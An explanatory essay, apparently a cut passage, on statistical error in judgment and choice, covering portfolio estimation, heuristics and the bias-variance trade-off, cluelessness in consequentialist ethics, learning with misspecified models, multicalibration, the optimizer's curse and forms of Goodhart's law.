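The draft uses two nearly identical assets to show how this can happen. Both have a true mean return of 8 per cent a year and a volatility of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. The investor should put half her money in each. If she estimates the first asset's mean return at 9 per cent, the model's optimal portfolio has 635 per cent of her money in that asset, financed by selling short 535 per cent of the other. An error of one percentage point produces this extreme portfolio because the model uses the estimated difference in returns as if it were the true one.

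More data would help the investor, but DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with 25 assets and values typical of the US stock market, the standard model needs about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division. That is 250 years, whereas investors usually use five or ten. With 50 assets, the model needs more than 6,000 months.

Some of the models that did better ignored only part of the information. One discarded the estimated mean returns, kept the estimates of risk, and banned short selling. It had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal division in four of the six data sets with results in the draft, although most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. DeMiguel and colleagues stress that they used equal division as a benchmark and were not recommending it. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) later replicated the comparison.

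### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians explain such results by dividing the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

When many people use the same method but each learns from a different random sample, their predictions can differ. Bias is the difference between their average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how far their predictions scatter around that average. Noise is the unpredictable part of the outcome, which no method can remove. A more flexible method can reduce bias because it can fit more patterns, but it is also more likely to fit chance patterns in the sample, which increases variance.

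Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with an invented temperature record. The true pattern over the year is a cubic curve, and the forecaster sees 30 noisy observations. A quadratic curve is biased because it cannot match the true pattern. A polynomial of degree ten can match it exactly, but its shape changes a lot from one sample to the next, so the quadratic makes better predictions on average.

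We can calculate the trade-off for a single cue. Suppose that the cue has a mean of zero and a variance of one, and is independent of everything else the agent knows. It raises the outcome by *b* for every unit, and the noise has variance *s*². If the agent estimates the weight from *n* observations, its estimate has a variance of about *s*²/*n*, which adds the same amount to its expected error. If it ignores the cue, it adds *b*² instead. Ignoring the cue is therefore better when

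*n* < *s*² / *b*²

With *s*² = 1 and *b* = 0.2, ignoring the cue adds 0.04 to the error and estimating its weight adds 1/*n*, so ignoring it is better with fewer than 25 observations. With 10 observations, estimating the weight adds 0.1, and the estimate has the wrong sign in about a quarter of samples if the noise follows a normal distribution. But ignoring the cue only reduces the total error from 1.10 to 1.04, because most of the error is noise in either case.

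An agent that uses the heuristic of ignoring the cue makes a systematic error, always predicting 0.2 too little when the cue is at 1 and 0.2 too much when it is at −1. An agent that estimates the weight from 10 observations avoids this error on average, but its estimate is typically wrong by about 0.3, in a direction that depends on the sample. The first agent accepts a fixed error to avoid one that is typically larger and varies with the sample. But the second agent's error changes only when it draws a new sample, so if it keeps one unlucky estimate for years, it will repeat that error too.

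An agent can more safely ignore a cue that overlaps with another. Suppose our cue has a correlation of 0.9 with one the agent already uses. The other cue then carries most of the same information, so ignoring ours adds only about 0.04 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.0076 to the error. Estimating our cue's weight still adds about 1/*n*, so the agent now needs about 130 observations before the cue is worth including. In 1975 Einhorn and Hogarth found that equal weighting tends to succeed under similar conditions, when cues are correlated, there are no more than ten objects per cue, and the cues explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome.

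Take-the-best sometimes loses nothing by stopping early. If the appropriate cue weights are, for example, 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight is larger than the sum of all later ones, so the later cues can never outweigh an earlier one. Take-the-best then makes the same choices as the weighted sum. Gigerenzer and colleagues found this pattern in 4 of the 20 data sets. When many cues have similar validity, equal weighting has the advantage because several weaker cues can correct an error from the strongest.

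But this pattern does not guarantee that take-the-best will do better. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that recalculates validities at each step, using only the pairs that earlier cues failed to separate. In an artificial environment with weights like those above and uncorrelated cues, take-the-best did worse, even though it had no bias. In another environment, where the cues overlapped heavily, it did better. Differences in variance explained almost all of both results.

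A common mistake, which Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) call the "bias bias", is to try to reduce bias without considering variance. Their example is a "hiatus rule", under which a company treats customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for nine months. The rule is probably biased, but it requires estimating only one number.

### Using all the information, but trusting it less

So far the agent has had two options, to use the cue's estimated weight in full or to ignore the cue. It could also multiply the estimate by some fraction *c*. The cue then adds

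(1 − *c*)²*b*² + *c*²*s*²/*n*

to the expected error. With 25 observations, both of the original options add 0.04, but halving the estimate adds only 0.02. With 10 observations the best fraction is about 0.29, which adds 0.029, compared with 0.04 for ignoring the cue and 0.1 for using the full estimate. At any sample size, the best fraction beats both extremes.

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, make this argument for heuristics in general. In their first regression model, the agent knows the direction of each cue and has a prior (its belief before seeing the data) that favours small weights. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink, but they also become more equal relative to one another. In the limit of an infinitely strong prior, the model makes the same choices as equal weighting. A second model has a prior that suppresses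 information about the overlap between cues. With a suitable decision rule, it becomes take-the-best in the same limit. Both heuristics are therefore extreme cases of models that use all the data.

Parpart and colleagues tested their models on the same 20 data sets, and a prior of intermediate strength did better than the heuristic in every one. This held for the first model whether it learned from 10, 20 or 115 pairs. When the agent knew the directions of the cues in advance, even a model with almost no prior beat equal weighting. This suggests that regression did badly in earlier tests partly because it gave some cues the wrong sign.

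Take-the-best did win one of their comparisons, on house prices, but only with little data. It beat ordinary regression when both learned from 20 pairs of houses but lost when they learned from 100. But this test was easier than predicting the prices of new houses. There were only 22 houses, and the researchers divided the 231 possible pairs at random, so the houses in a test pair had usually appeared in other pairs during training.

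Gigerenzer and Brighton had claimed that, where using less information gives more accurate judgments, a mind would gain nothing from complex strategies even if they took no effort. The results of Parpart and colleagues contradict this. Ignoring information beat regression because regression overfit the data, and an agent can correct for overfitting without discarding any information.

The agent still has to decide how strong its prior should be, though. Parpart and colleagues compared a range of strengths by their accuracy on the test pairs, which an agent cannot see in advance. The best fraction in our example also depends on *b*, which the agent is trying to estimate. With only four observations, halving the estimate would add 0.0725, which is worse than ignoring the cue. An agent with enough data can set some aside to test different strengths, but heuristics are most useful when data are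 scarce. Parpart and colleagues also leave computing limits out of their argument, but accept that people may use heuristics because the better models are too hard to compute.

### The dispute with Kahneman and Tversky

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began arguing that people rely on quick mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which lead to predictable errors called cognitive biases. Their research programme made heuristics known mainly as a source of mistakes. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) mentions several of these biases. In anchoring, a person's estimate stays too close to the number she started from. In the conjunction fallacy, she thinks two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own. In base-rate neglect, she ignores how common something is.

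Suppose one machine in 100 is faulty, and a test flags every faulty machine and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 machines, the test flags 10 faulty and 99 sound, so only about 9 per cent of the flagged machines are faulty. Someone who ignores the base rate might put the figure at 90 per cent, and will overestimate the danger of every rare fault in the same way.

Lower variance cannot justify this mistake, because the problem gives every number exactly. The person has nothing to estimate, so ignoring one of the numbers only adds bias. In the city and house-price tasks, however, nobody knew the right weights. Many of the two schools' findings are compatible because they come from different kinds of task. The schools disagree more about which kind is typical of everyday life, and about whether probability theory is the right standard for judging people.

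Gigerenzer and Brighton acknowledge that Kahneman and Tversky's programme described heuristics as sometimes useful, but object that almost every experiment aimed to show people breaking a rule of logic or probability. They also complain that labels such as "availability" and "anchoring" replaced precise models, which makes it hard to say when a heuristic will succeed. Gigerenzer and colleagues add that psychologists reported in the 1960s that people give base rates too much weight, and in the 1970s that they give them too little. Take-the-best could produce both results, depending on where a person ranks the base rate among the cues. A precise model can therefore account for both findings, though it may not be the correct explanation. A person who ranked the base rate last would still get the machine problem wrong.

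Some evidence suggests that people adapt their heuristics to the task. Rieskamp and Otto asked participants to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy, using six cues. For the first 24 pairs nobody received feedback, and about 30 per cent of choices matched take-the-best. One group then received feedback that agreed with take-the-best about 90 per cent of the time, and began to make such choices more often. In the other group, the feedback usually agreed with a weighted sum of all the cues, and choices matching take-the-best became rarer. Rieskamp and Hoffrage gave people either 50 or 20 seconds to judge which of four companies had the highest profit. Choices made under the 20-second limit fitted a version of take-the-best most closely, while those made under the 50-second limit were closest to a method that combined several cues.

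### Resource-rational analysis

If people change their methods when time is short, it seems unfair to judge a method by its accuracy alone. Resource-rational analysis also takes account of what it costs to think. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as the use of strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited time and computing power. We can express this as

net value = expected value of the result − cost of the time and computation used

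Suppose a right answer is worth £100. A simple method is right 71 per cent of the time and uses 2.4 cues, while a more elaborate one is right 74 per cent of the time and uses 7.7. If the effort of using each cue is worth £1, the simple method is worth £68.60 and the elaborate one £66.30. If the effort is worth 50p, the elaborate method is slightly better, at £70.15 compared with £69.80. The two methods are equally good at about 57p per cue.

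The approach draws on bounded optimality, an idea that Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed for artificial intelligence in 1995. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is always attainable, because it only compares programs that the machine can run. However, the best program may be very hard to find. Lieder and Griffiths assume that the mind uses its resources well, but people may not have found their best strategies.

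This approach can explain some biases as errors worth accepting to save effort. Suppose the right answer is 100 and a person's first guess is 60. Each further round of thought halves her remaining error but takes effort that is as bad for her as 3 points of error. Her error falls from 40 to 20, then 10, then 5. Another round would remove only 2.5 points, so she stops at 95. If she had started at 140, she would have stopped at 105. She stops at the best moment in both cases, but her answers stay too close to where she began, a pattern Kahneman and Tversky called anchoring.

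Critics object that a researcher can explain almost any behaviour this way by choosing suitable penalties. If our person had stopped at 80, we could say each round of thought carries a 15-point penalty. We could also question whether stopping at 95 was the best she could do. If she had noticed that she always stops 5 points short, she could have moved her answer another 5 points with almost no extra thought. We can call her behaviour optimal only if we assume she cannot notice this.

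Defenders reply that the theory makes testable predictions, such as when people will think too little and when too much. Researchers can also base the costs on separate measurements of how the mind works. For example, if other experiments show that looking up a cue costs someone £1, the model predicts that she will use the simple method for a £100 prize and switch to the elaborate one when the prize exceeds about £177. If she switches at £120 or never switches, the model is wrong. But the reply only works if researchers settle the costs and the list of methods available to her before they look at her choices. Even a correct prediction would show only that she chose well between those two methods, since researchers may have left a better one off the list.

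## Systematic and occasional error

A baker makes 200 loaves every day. Customers want an average of 210 on dry days and 190 on rainy days, and half of all days are rainy. She therefore makes 10 loaves too few on a typical dry day and 10 too many on a typical rainy one. If demand varied only with the weather, and each missed sale or unsold loaf cost her £1, she would lose £10 every day, even though her average error over the year would be zero.

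### Defining the two kinds of error

An agent's error is its estimate minus the true value. The error is systematic if its average differs from zero in at least one recurring kind of situation, and occasional if its average is zero in every recurring kind. The baker's error is therefore systematic when we treat dry days and rainy days as separate kinds.

Systematic errors differ from occasional ones in having a consistent direction, and either kind can be frequent or rare. Suppose demand on rainy days varies by about 20 loaves around an average of 190. A baker who makes exactly 190 loaves every rainy day will nearly always make too many or too few, but these errors are occasional because they have no consistent direction. If she makes 60 loaves too few every Christmas Eve, the error is systematic even though it happens only once a year, and the shortfalls add up over the years.

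An error's size doesn't determine whether it is systematic either. Suppose that on match days customers want 280 loaves if the home team wins and 120 if it loses, with both results equally likely. If she bakes 200, she is always off by 80 loaves, but her error averages zero over match days. If she miscounts and makes one loaf too many every day, the error is tiny but systematic, and it wastes 365 loaves a year.

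Whether an error is systematic depends on which kinds of situation we distinguish. If we separate wins from losses, the match-day error becomes systematic, because the baker makes 80 loaves too few after every win and 80 too many after every loss. If we treated each day as its own kind, every error would have a fixed size and direction within its kind, but no kind would recur. To call an error systematic, we therefore have to say in which kind of situation it recurs. The baker also needs to recognise that kind in time to act on it, so separating wins from losses doesn't help her if the match starts after she has baked.

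### The argument that omitted details cancel

People often defend a simplified model by saying that the details it leaves out will average out. Suppose a builder prices a house by adding up standard prices for 100 items, such as the roof and the wiring. She ignores everything that makes an item on this particular site cost more or less than usual. To conclude that her errors will cancel, she needs four premises:

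1. There are many omitted details, and none is much larger than the rest.
2. They are roughly independent of one another.
3. None of them points in a known direction.
4. Her choices do not depend on them.

If each of *n* errors has a standard deviation of 1 and each pair has a correlation of ρ, then

standard deviation of the average error = √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*)

If the builder's errors on 100 items are independent and each is typically £1,000, the average error per item will typically be about £100, or 0.10 of the typical error on a single item.

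As the number of items grows, the average error typically shrinks but the total error grows. The standard deviation of the total is £10,000 for 100 items and would be £100,000 for 10,000 items. The builder's profit depends on the total, so having more items helps her only by making her error smaller relative to the price of the house. Having many items also does little to offset one dominant error. If the error for the foundations has a standard deviation of £50,000 and the other 99 errors have £1,000 each, the total has a standard deviation of about £51,000, nearly all of it from the foundations.

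The errors aren't independent if something affects many items at once, such as a rise in wages. A correlation of only 0.1 between each pair of errors raises the standard deviation of the average of her 100 errors from 0.10 to 0.33, about the same as for nine independent errors. Dividing the house into 1,000 items lowers it only to 0.32, and no number of items can bring it below 0.316, the square root of 0.1.

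If the errors do have a direction, they add up as their number grows. A builder might forget necessary tasks more often than she includes unnecessary ones, so that each item costs, on average, £200 more than she expects. Over 100 items, she will be short by an average of £20,000.

The premise is only that she knows of no direction in the errors, so there may still be one. Suppose the errors average either +£200 or −£200 per item, and she considers both equally likely. Her expected error is zero, but her average error will approach either +£200 or −£200 as the number of items grows. From her point of view the errors are correlated, because learning the direction of one would give her evidence about the others.

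Her choices can also depend on the omitted details without her noticing. If customers take the cheapest of several quotes, she will tend to win the jobs she has underpriced, even if her errors average out across all her quotes.

### Consequences nobody can foresee

Moral philosophers have argued about cancellation in a much harder case, the long-term effects of ordinary actions. According to consequentialism, an action's moral status depends entirely on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman objected that we have almost no idea what those consequences are. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out his argument that a very large number of actions help determine which people will exist, and that the effects of those people's lives spread indefinitely, so we can foresee only a tiny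 fraction of the consequences.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives that day, and so everything the child and its descendants do. She denies that such effects fade like ripples on a pond. She also denies that they cancel out, because a sum of independent effects tends to grow with their number.

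Suppose helping the woman benefits her by 1 and has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each independently worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. The total of these effects has a standard deviation of 100, so it will almost certainly be larger than the benefit to her, whether it is good or bad. Helping therefore has only about a 50.4 per cent chance of turning out better than walking on.

But Greaves argues that this does not make the decision any harder. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking on does. The unforeseen effects therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value between the two actions, and helping is still better by 1. In our example, repetition would also bring the actual total close to the expected total. If people performed a million such acts with independent effects, the foreseeable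 benefit would total 1,000,000 and the unforeseen effects would have a standard deviation of only 100,000.

Lenman had objected that this kind of reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, by which we assign equal probabilities to possibilities when our evidence favours none of them. The principle can give contradictory results. If we know only that someone is about to take a book off a shelf, the chance of a red cover is one half if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one in ten if we list ten colours. Greaves concedes that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies, but replies that abandoning it altogether would also undermine ordinary reasoning about coins and medical trials. She thinks it clearly applies when each story has an exact counterpart.

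She calls such cases simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have some reason to think one action's unforeseen effects will tend to be better, some reason to think the other's will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is giving money for bednets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so indifference does not apply.

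In simple cluelessness, the neglected effects are like an occasional error, with no tendency in either direction, but in complex cluelessness they may be systematic. If a larger population is harmful, every donation that enlarges it does harm, and a million donations multiply that harm. Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

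Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, applied the problem to a choice between two charities, and Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, added illustrative numbers. One donation saves a child from malaria, worth 10, and the other grants a sick child's wish, worth 1. The outcome for future generations is worth −100 if resources run out and +50 if they do not. The chance of depletion is 30 per cent after the wish donation, but after the malaria donation the donor can say only that it lies between 30 and 80 per cent. The wish donation therefore has an expected value of 1 − 30 + 35 = 6, while that of the malaria donation could be anything from −60 to +15. The malaria donation is better only if its chance of depletion is below 36 per cent, so an increase of six percentage points would cancel its advantage.

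Kollin and colleagues propose that the donor should set aside, or "bracket", the people for whom she cannot tell which option is better. She can then compare 10 with 1 and choose the malaria charity. They acknowledge that this method can rank options in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, though they argue that a suitable version for series of choices prevents an agent from losing value this way. Bracketing lets the donor decide, but it does not reduce her error. If the true chance of depletion after the malaria donation were 50 per cent, that donation would be worth −15, which is 21 less than the alternative, and every donor who followed the rule would make the same mistake.

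Some of these effects can be investigated. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, distinguishes effects that depend on countless small circumstances, such as which child a couple conceives, from effects that would occur under a wide range of conditions. He argues that we can set the first kind aside and study the second, because effects of the second kind should recur wherever people do the same thing. The charity evaluator GiveWell looked for such effects in the work of the Against Malaria Foundation, including insecticide resistance and skilled workers being drawn away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits.

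This answer works best for harms that appear within a few years. On population growth, Friederich points to decades in which poverty and child mortality fell without the ecological collapse that some writers had predicted. That is evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts, but it doesn't show what will happen over centuries. He accepts that past results are much harder to study for some other projects, such as research into reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, which might weaken governments' efforts to cut emissions.

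Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is always a fact about what would have happened if we had acted differently. If you helped an old lady when you could have gone to the pub, he thinks there is no truth about which ticket would have won the next lottery if you had gone, let alone which children would have been born. On this view, the actual value of the option you rejected is often undefined, and so is any error in estimating it. The option can still have an expected value based on probabilities, and Hájek considers this as one way to rescue consequentialism.

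### Learning with the wrong model

The donor gets almost no feedback about the distant future. Even an agent with plenty of feedback may fail to discover its systematic errors, depending on which explanations it considers.

Suppose a learner watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.6. One head and one tail have a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under the second hypothesis and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 under the first, so each such pair multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5. If the learner starts with even odds, then after 50 heads and 50 tails the odds are more than 600 million to one. The learner becomes virtually certain of 0.6 and keeps predicting 60 heads in every 100 tosses.

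This is an instance of a theorem that Robert Berk proved in 1966. The survey *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives a modern version. Even if all of a Bayesian learner's hypotheses are false, its beliefs concentrate, under certain technical conditions, on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. The probability it assigns to clearly worse hypotheses shrinks exponentially as data accumulate.

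The nearest hypothesis in this sense is not always the closest in number. If the true chance of heads is 0.1 and the learner considers only 0.01 and 0.25, it will settle on 0.25. Although 0.01 is closer to 0.1, it makes heads so improbable that each head is strong evidence against it.

When two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the learner may never settle on one. If the coin is fair and the learner considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads, each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75 and each tail triples the odds in favour of 0.25. A lead of five heads gives odds of 243 to one, but the lead keeps reversing, so the learner swings forever between being nearly certain of one wrong hypothesis and nearly certain of the other.

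More data do not help this learner because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another. In 1,000 tosses, a learner that believes the probability of heads is 0.6 expects about 600 heads and will see about 500, which is more than six standard deviations below its prediction. Checking the prediction against the results would show that something was wrong, but Bayesian updating includes no such check.

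### When actions shape the evidence

The learner's beliefs don't affect how the coin lands, but many agents influence what they observe, and this can hide an error completely. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, defined an equilibrium for such agents. The agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs, and of the beliefs it considers possible, it holds those that best fit the data this policy produces.

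One of the examples in their survey concerns an overconfident worker. Her output is

output = (ability + effort) × return + noise

where the return is the amount that each unit of effort adds. Suppose her ability is 2 and the return is 6, but she is sure that her ability is 5. Effort *a* costs her *a*²/2, so her best effort equals whatever she believes the return to be. Even if she starts with the correct belief and chooses an effort of 6, her average output will be (2 + 6) × 6 = 48. She expected 66. Since she never doubts her ability, she concludes that the return is only 48/11, or about 4.4, and reduces her effort to match. Her output then falls to about 38, so she lowers her estimate again.

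She ends up with an effort of 4 and a belief that the return is 4. Her average output is (2 + 4) × 6 = 36, which matches the (5 + 4) × 4 = 36 she now expects. After subtracting the cost of effort, she averages 28, when she could have averaged 30. She started with a correct belief about the return, and experience led her away from it. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack studied this spiral in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018) and called such learning self-defeating.

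The survey also describes how a buyer of used cars can get stuck in a similar way by ignoring why sellers accept her offers. Suppose that sellers value their cars at anything from £0 to £10,000 with equal probability, and that each car is worth £3,000 more to the buyer than to its owner. She names a price, and an owner sells if the car is worth less than that to him. A low price therefore attracts only the poorer cars, but the buyer believes that price has no effect on quality.

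At £2,000 she buys one car in five, and those cars are worth £4,000 to her on average. She makes £2,000 on each, or £400 per offer. She expects that £3,000 would buy three cars in ten, still worth £4,000 on average, earning her £300 per offer. In fact, the higher price would attract cars worth £4,500 on average and earn her £450 per offer. She stays at £2,000, and every batch she buys confirms her estimate of £4,000.

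Some agents never settle on one action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10, with average sales of 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The low price is much better, with an average revenue of 68 against 20, but the monopolist considers only demand curves that are flatter than the true one. After a long period at the low price, the best-fitting curve predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist raises the price. Poor sales at the high price then make the low price look better again. If the frequencies of the two prices settle, the monopolist charges the high price in one of every 36 periods on average, and each time earns an average of 48 less than the low price would have brought in.

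Esponda and Pouzo show that caring about the future gives an agent no reason to leave such a resting point to experiment, provided that all its best-fitting hypotheses agree about the actions it takes. The agent expects its next observations to leave its beliefs unchanged, so it sees no value in collecting information. Esponda and Pouzo assume that agents never suspect that their models are wrong, but they mention a growing literature on agents that do, and on which wrong models are likely to survive.

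### Testing for systematic error

A residual is the true value minus the agent's estimate. If an error is systematic, something about the situation predicts the residual. A test for systematic error is any rule that assigns a number to each situation using information available before the outcome. The test detects an error if the product of this number and the residual has a nonzero average.

The baker's residuals average zero over the year, so a test that assigns 1 to every day detects no systematic error. A test that assigns 1 to dry days and −1 to rainy days gives an average of 10. She can use this result to correct the error, by making 210 loaves on dry days and 190 on rainy ones. If demand has a standard deviation of 20 around its average for each kind of weather, this change reduces her mean squared error from 20² + 10² = 500 to 400. The remaining 400 is occasional error, which can't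 be predicted from the weather.

Detecting an error takes time. Her average residual over *n* rainy days has a standard deviation of 20/√*n*, so she needs about 16 rainy days before an error of 10 is two standard deviations from zero. If the error occurred on only one day a year, this would take 16 years. An error of one loaf every day would take 1,600 days, or more than four years. If she tests 100 patterns that do not exist, using the usual 5 per cent threshold, about five will appear real, so she should check any discovery on new data.

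Finding systematic error depends on which tests someone chooses to run. Suppose a lender gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 20 per cent chance of default, and 200 of them default. The forecasts are calibrated, which means that events given a certain probability happen at that rate. But if 10 per cent of the 500 employees default and 30 per cent of the 500 self-employed borrowers do, the forecasts are 10 percentage points too high for employees and 10 points too low for the self-employed.

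Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018, extends calibration to every group in a stated collection. The groups may overlap. If *f* is the forecast and *y* is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, then for every group *g* in the collection and every forecast value *v*, the average residual must satisfy

|*E*(*y* − *f*, given *g* and *f* = *v*)| ≤ α

where α is the largest average error that the lender will accept. In practice the condition leaves out combinations of group and forecast that are too rare to measure.

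A program can achieve this by repeated correction. It searches for a group and a forecast value that break the condition, shifts those forecasts by their average residual, and searches again. Each correction reduces the mean squared error by at least α² times the share of cases it affects. The mean squared error of probability forecasts is between 0 and 1, so the process must stop. If α is 0.05 and the program ignores combinations with fewer than 1 per cent of cases, it needs at most 1/(0.01 × 0.05²) = 40,000 corrections.

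The result guarantees that forecasts pass every test in the collection, but they may fail other tests. Suppose the lender checks employees, the self-employed, borrowers under 40 and borrowers over 40, and that the four combinations of age and job are equally common. Young employees and older self-employed borrowers default 10 per cent of the time, and the other two combinations 30 per cent. Each of the four groups checked then has a default rate of 20 per cent, so a forecast of 20 per cent for everyone passes all four tests, although it is wrong by 10 percentage points for every combination.

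The lender could add the combinations to the collection, but it cannot add every possible group. Even 100 two-valued features define far more groups than any computer could search, and most of them would contain too few borrowers to test. The lender also cannot test groups defined by something it never recorded.

Tests also require observed outcomes. A lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, and the car buyer never sees the cars that a higher price would attract. Her estimate of £4,000 is correct at the price she pays, so it would pass any test based only on that price. To discover her mistake, she would have to offer £3,000 often enough to notice that the cars are better. She would need to buy about 12 cars at that price, which would take around 40 offers, for the difference of £500 to reach two standard deviations. By her own calculation, the experiment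 would cost her £4,000 and she would learn nothing from it.

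## How choosing the best-looking option creates bias

When customers take the cheapest of several quotes, a builder tends to win the jobs she has underpriced. An agent that chooses among its own estimates has a similar problem. Suppose a foundation can fund one of ten equally good research projects, and its reviewers estimate how much good each would do, with independent errors that average zero. The foundation funds the project with the highest estimate, which is nearly always one that the reviewers overrated. The estimate for the funded project is therefore too high on average, even though the reviewers have no general tendency to overrate projects.

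If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of ten errors is about 1.5 on average, so the foundation overrates its chosen project by that much. The average rises to about 2.5 with 100 projects and 3.2 with 1,000. For a large number of projects *n*, it grows roughly as √(2 ln *n*).

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler studied this effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It does not require equally good options or normal errors. The winner's estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best project. On average, the estimate for the truly best project equals its true value, which is at least as high as the winner's true value. So the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if errors sometimes change which project ranks first.

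The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better. With two projects whose true values differ by *d*, and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1,

expected disappointment = 0.564 × e^(−*d*²/4)

The expected overestimate is 0.56 when the projects are equally good, 0.21 when they differ by 2, and 0.06 when they differ by 3. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the original paper's simulated figures because of a programming error, but the corrected figures still shrink as the gap between the projects widens.

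### Disappointment and harm

The foundation that chose among ten equally good projects was disappointed, but it lost nothing by its choice. Picking the highest estimate can also be right when the projects differ. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and so do the errors, independently. Then

expected true value = estimate × variance of values / (variance of values + variance of errors)

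If the two variances are equal, the expected true value is half the estimate. With both variances at 1, the best-looking of ten projects has an average estimate of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For the best-looking of 100, these averages are 3.5 and 1.8. With more candidates, the foundation's chosen project falls further short of its estimate on average, but it is also a better project.

The curse does cause harm if the foundation compares the winner with something whose value it knows. If it could get a guaranteed benefit of 1.5 by spending the money elsewhere, it would wrongly fund a project that looked worth 2.2 but was really worth 1.1. It can also choose wrongly when some estimates are less reliable than others. A project with an estimate of 3 and an error variance of 1 is worth 1.5 on average, while one with an estimate of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 is worth 1.6.

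### When errors have heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Heavy-tailed errors can make a very high score almost meaningless. Suppose half of all projects are good (value 1) and half are worthless (value 0), and a project's score is its value plus an independent error. The table gives the chance that a project is good if its score is above a threshold, for three kinds of error: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with a mean of 1, and a power law in which the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³ (for *x* of at least 1).

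| Score above | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A good project worth 1 needs an error above 9 to score above 10, while a worthless project needs an error above 10. With normal errors, the good project is thousands of times more likely to score that high. With exponential errors, it is 2.7 times as likely to pass any given threshold. With power-law errors, it is only 1.4 times as likely to score above 10, and the ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

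If errors are independent of value, a project that scores above a threshold is at least as likely to be good as one picked at random, even when the errors follow a power law. This is because a higher value can only improve a project's chance of passing the threshold. Extreme selection can still lose the benefit that moderate selection would have given.

### Forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a broader version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) describes four forms of Goodhart effect, which often occur together. In each, optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for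 it.

Suppose the foundation wants to fund able scientists and ranks them by how many papers they have published. The regressional form arises because the count depends partly on luck, so the foundation selects for luck as well as ability. The extremal form arises if the count tracks ability between 5 and 50 papers, but most people with 500 have put their names on other people's work. The causal form arises if the foundation starts paying scientists per paper and they respond by splitting each study into three, because the foundation's own action has then broken the link between paper count and ability. In the adversarial form, someone with different goals breaks that link, for example an applicant who buys fake papers.

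Demski and Garrabrant consider the regressional form the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because the proxy can work well throughout the observed range and then fail with little warning outside it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional one does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection has some force, because with normally distributed errors a higher score still means a higher expected value, so the measure remains useful as a target.

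### Conditions for over-optimisation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the proxy as the goal plus an error and study how the proxy and goal correlate among the options with the highest proxy scores. They call Goodhart's law weak if further optimisation of the proxy is useless, and strong if it is harmful. When the error is independent of the goal, and the goal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, exponential errors give the weak form. Power-law errors give the strong form, in which the expected value of the goal first rises with the proxy score, then falls back to the average for a random option. If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation among the highest-scoring options approaches 1.

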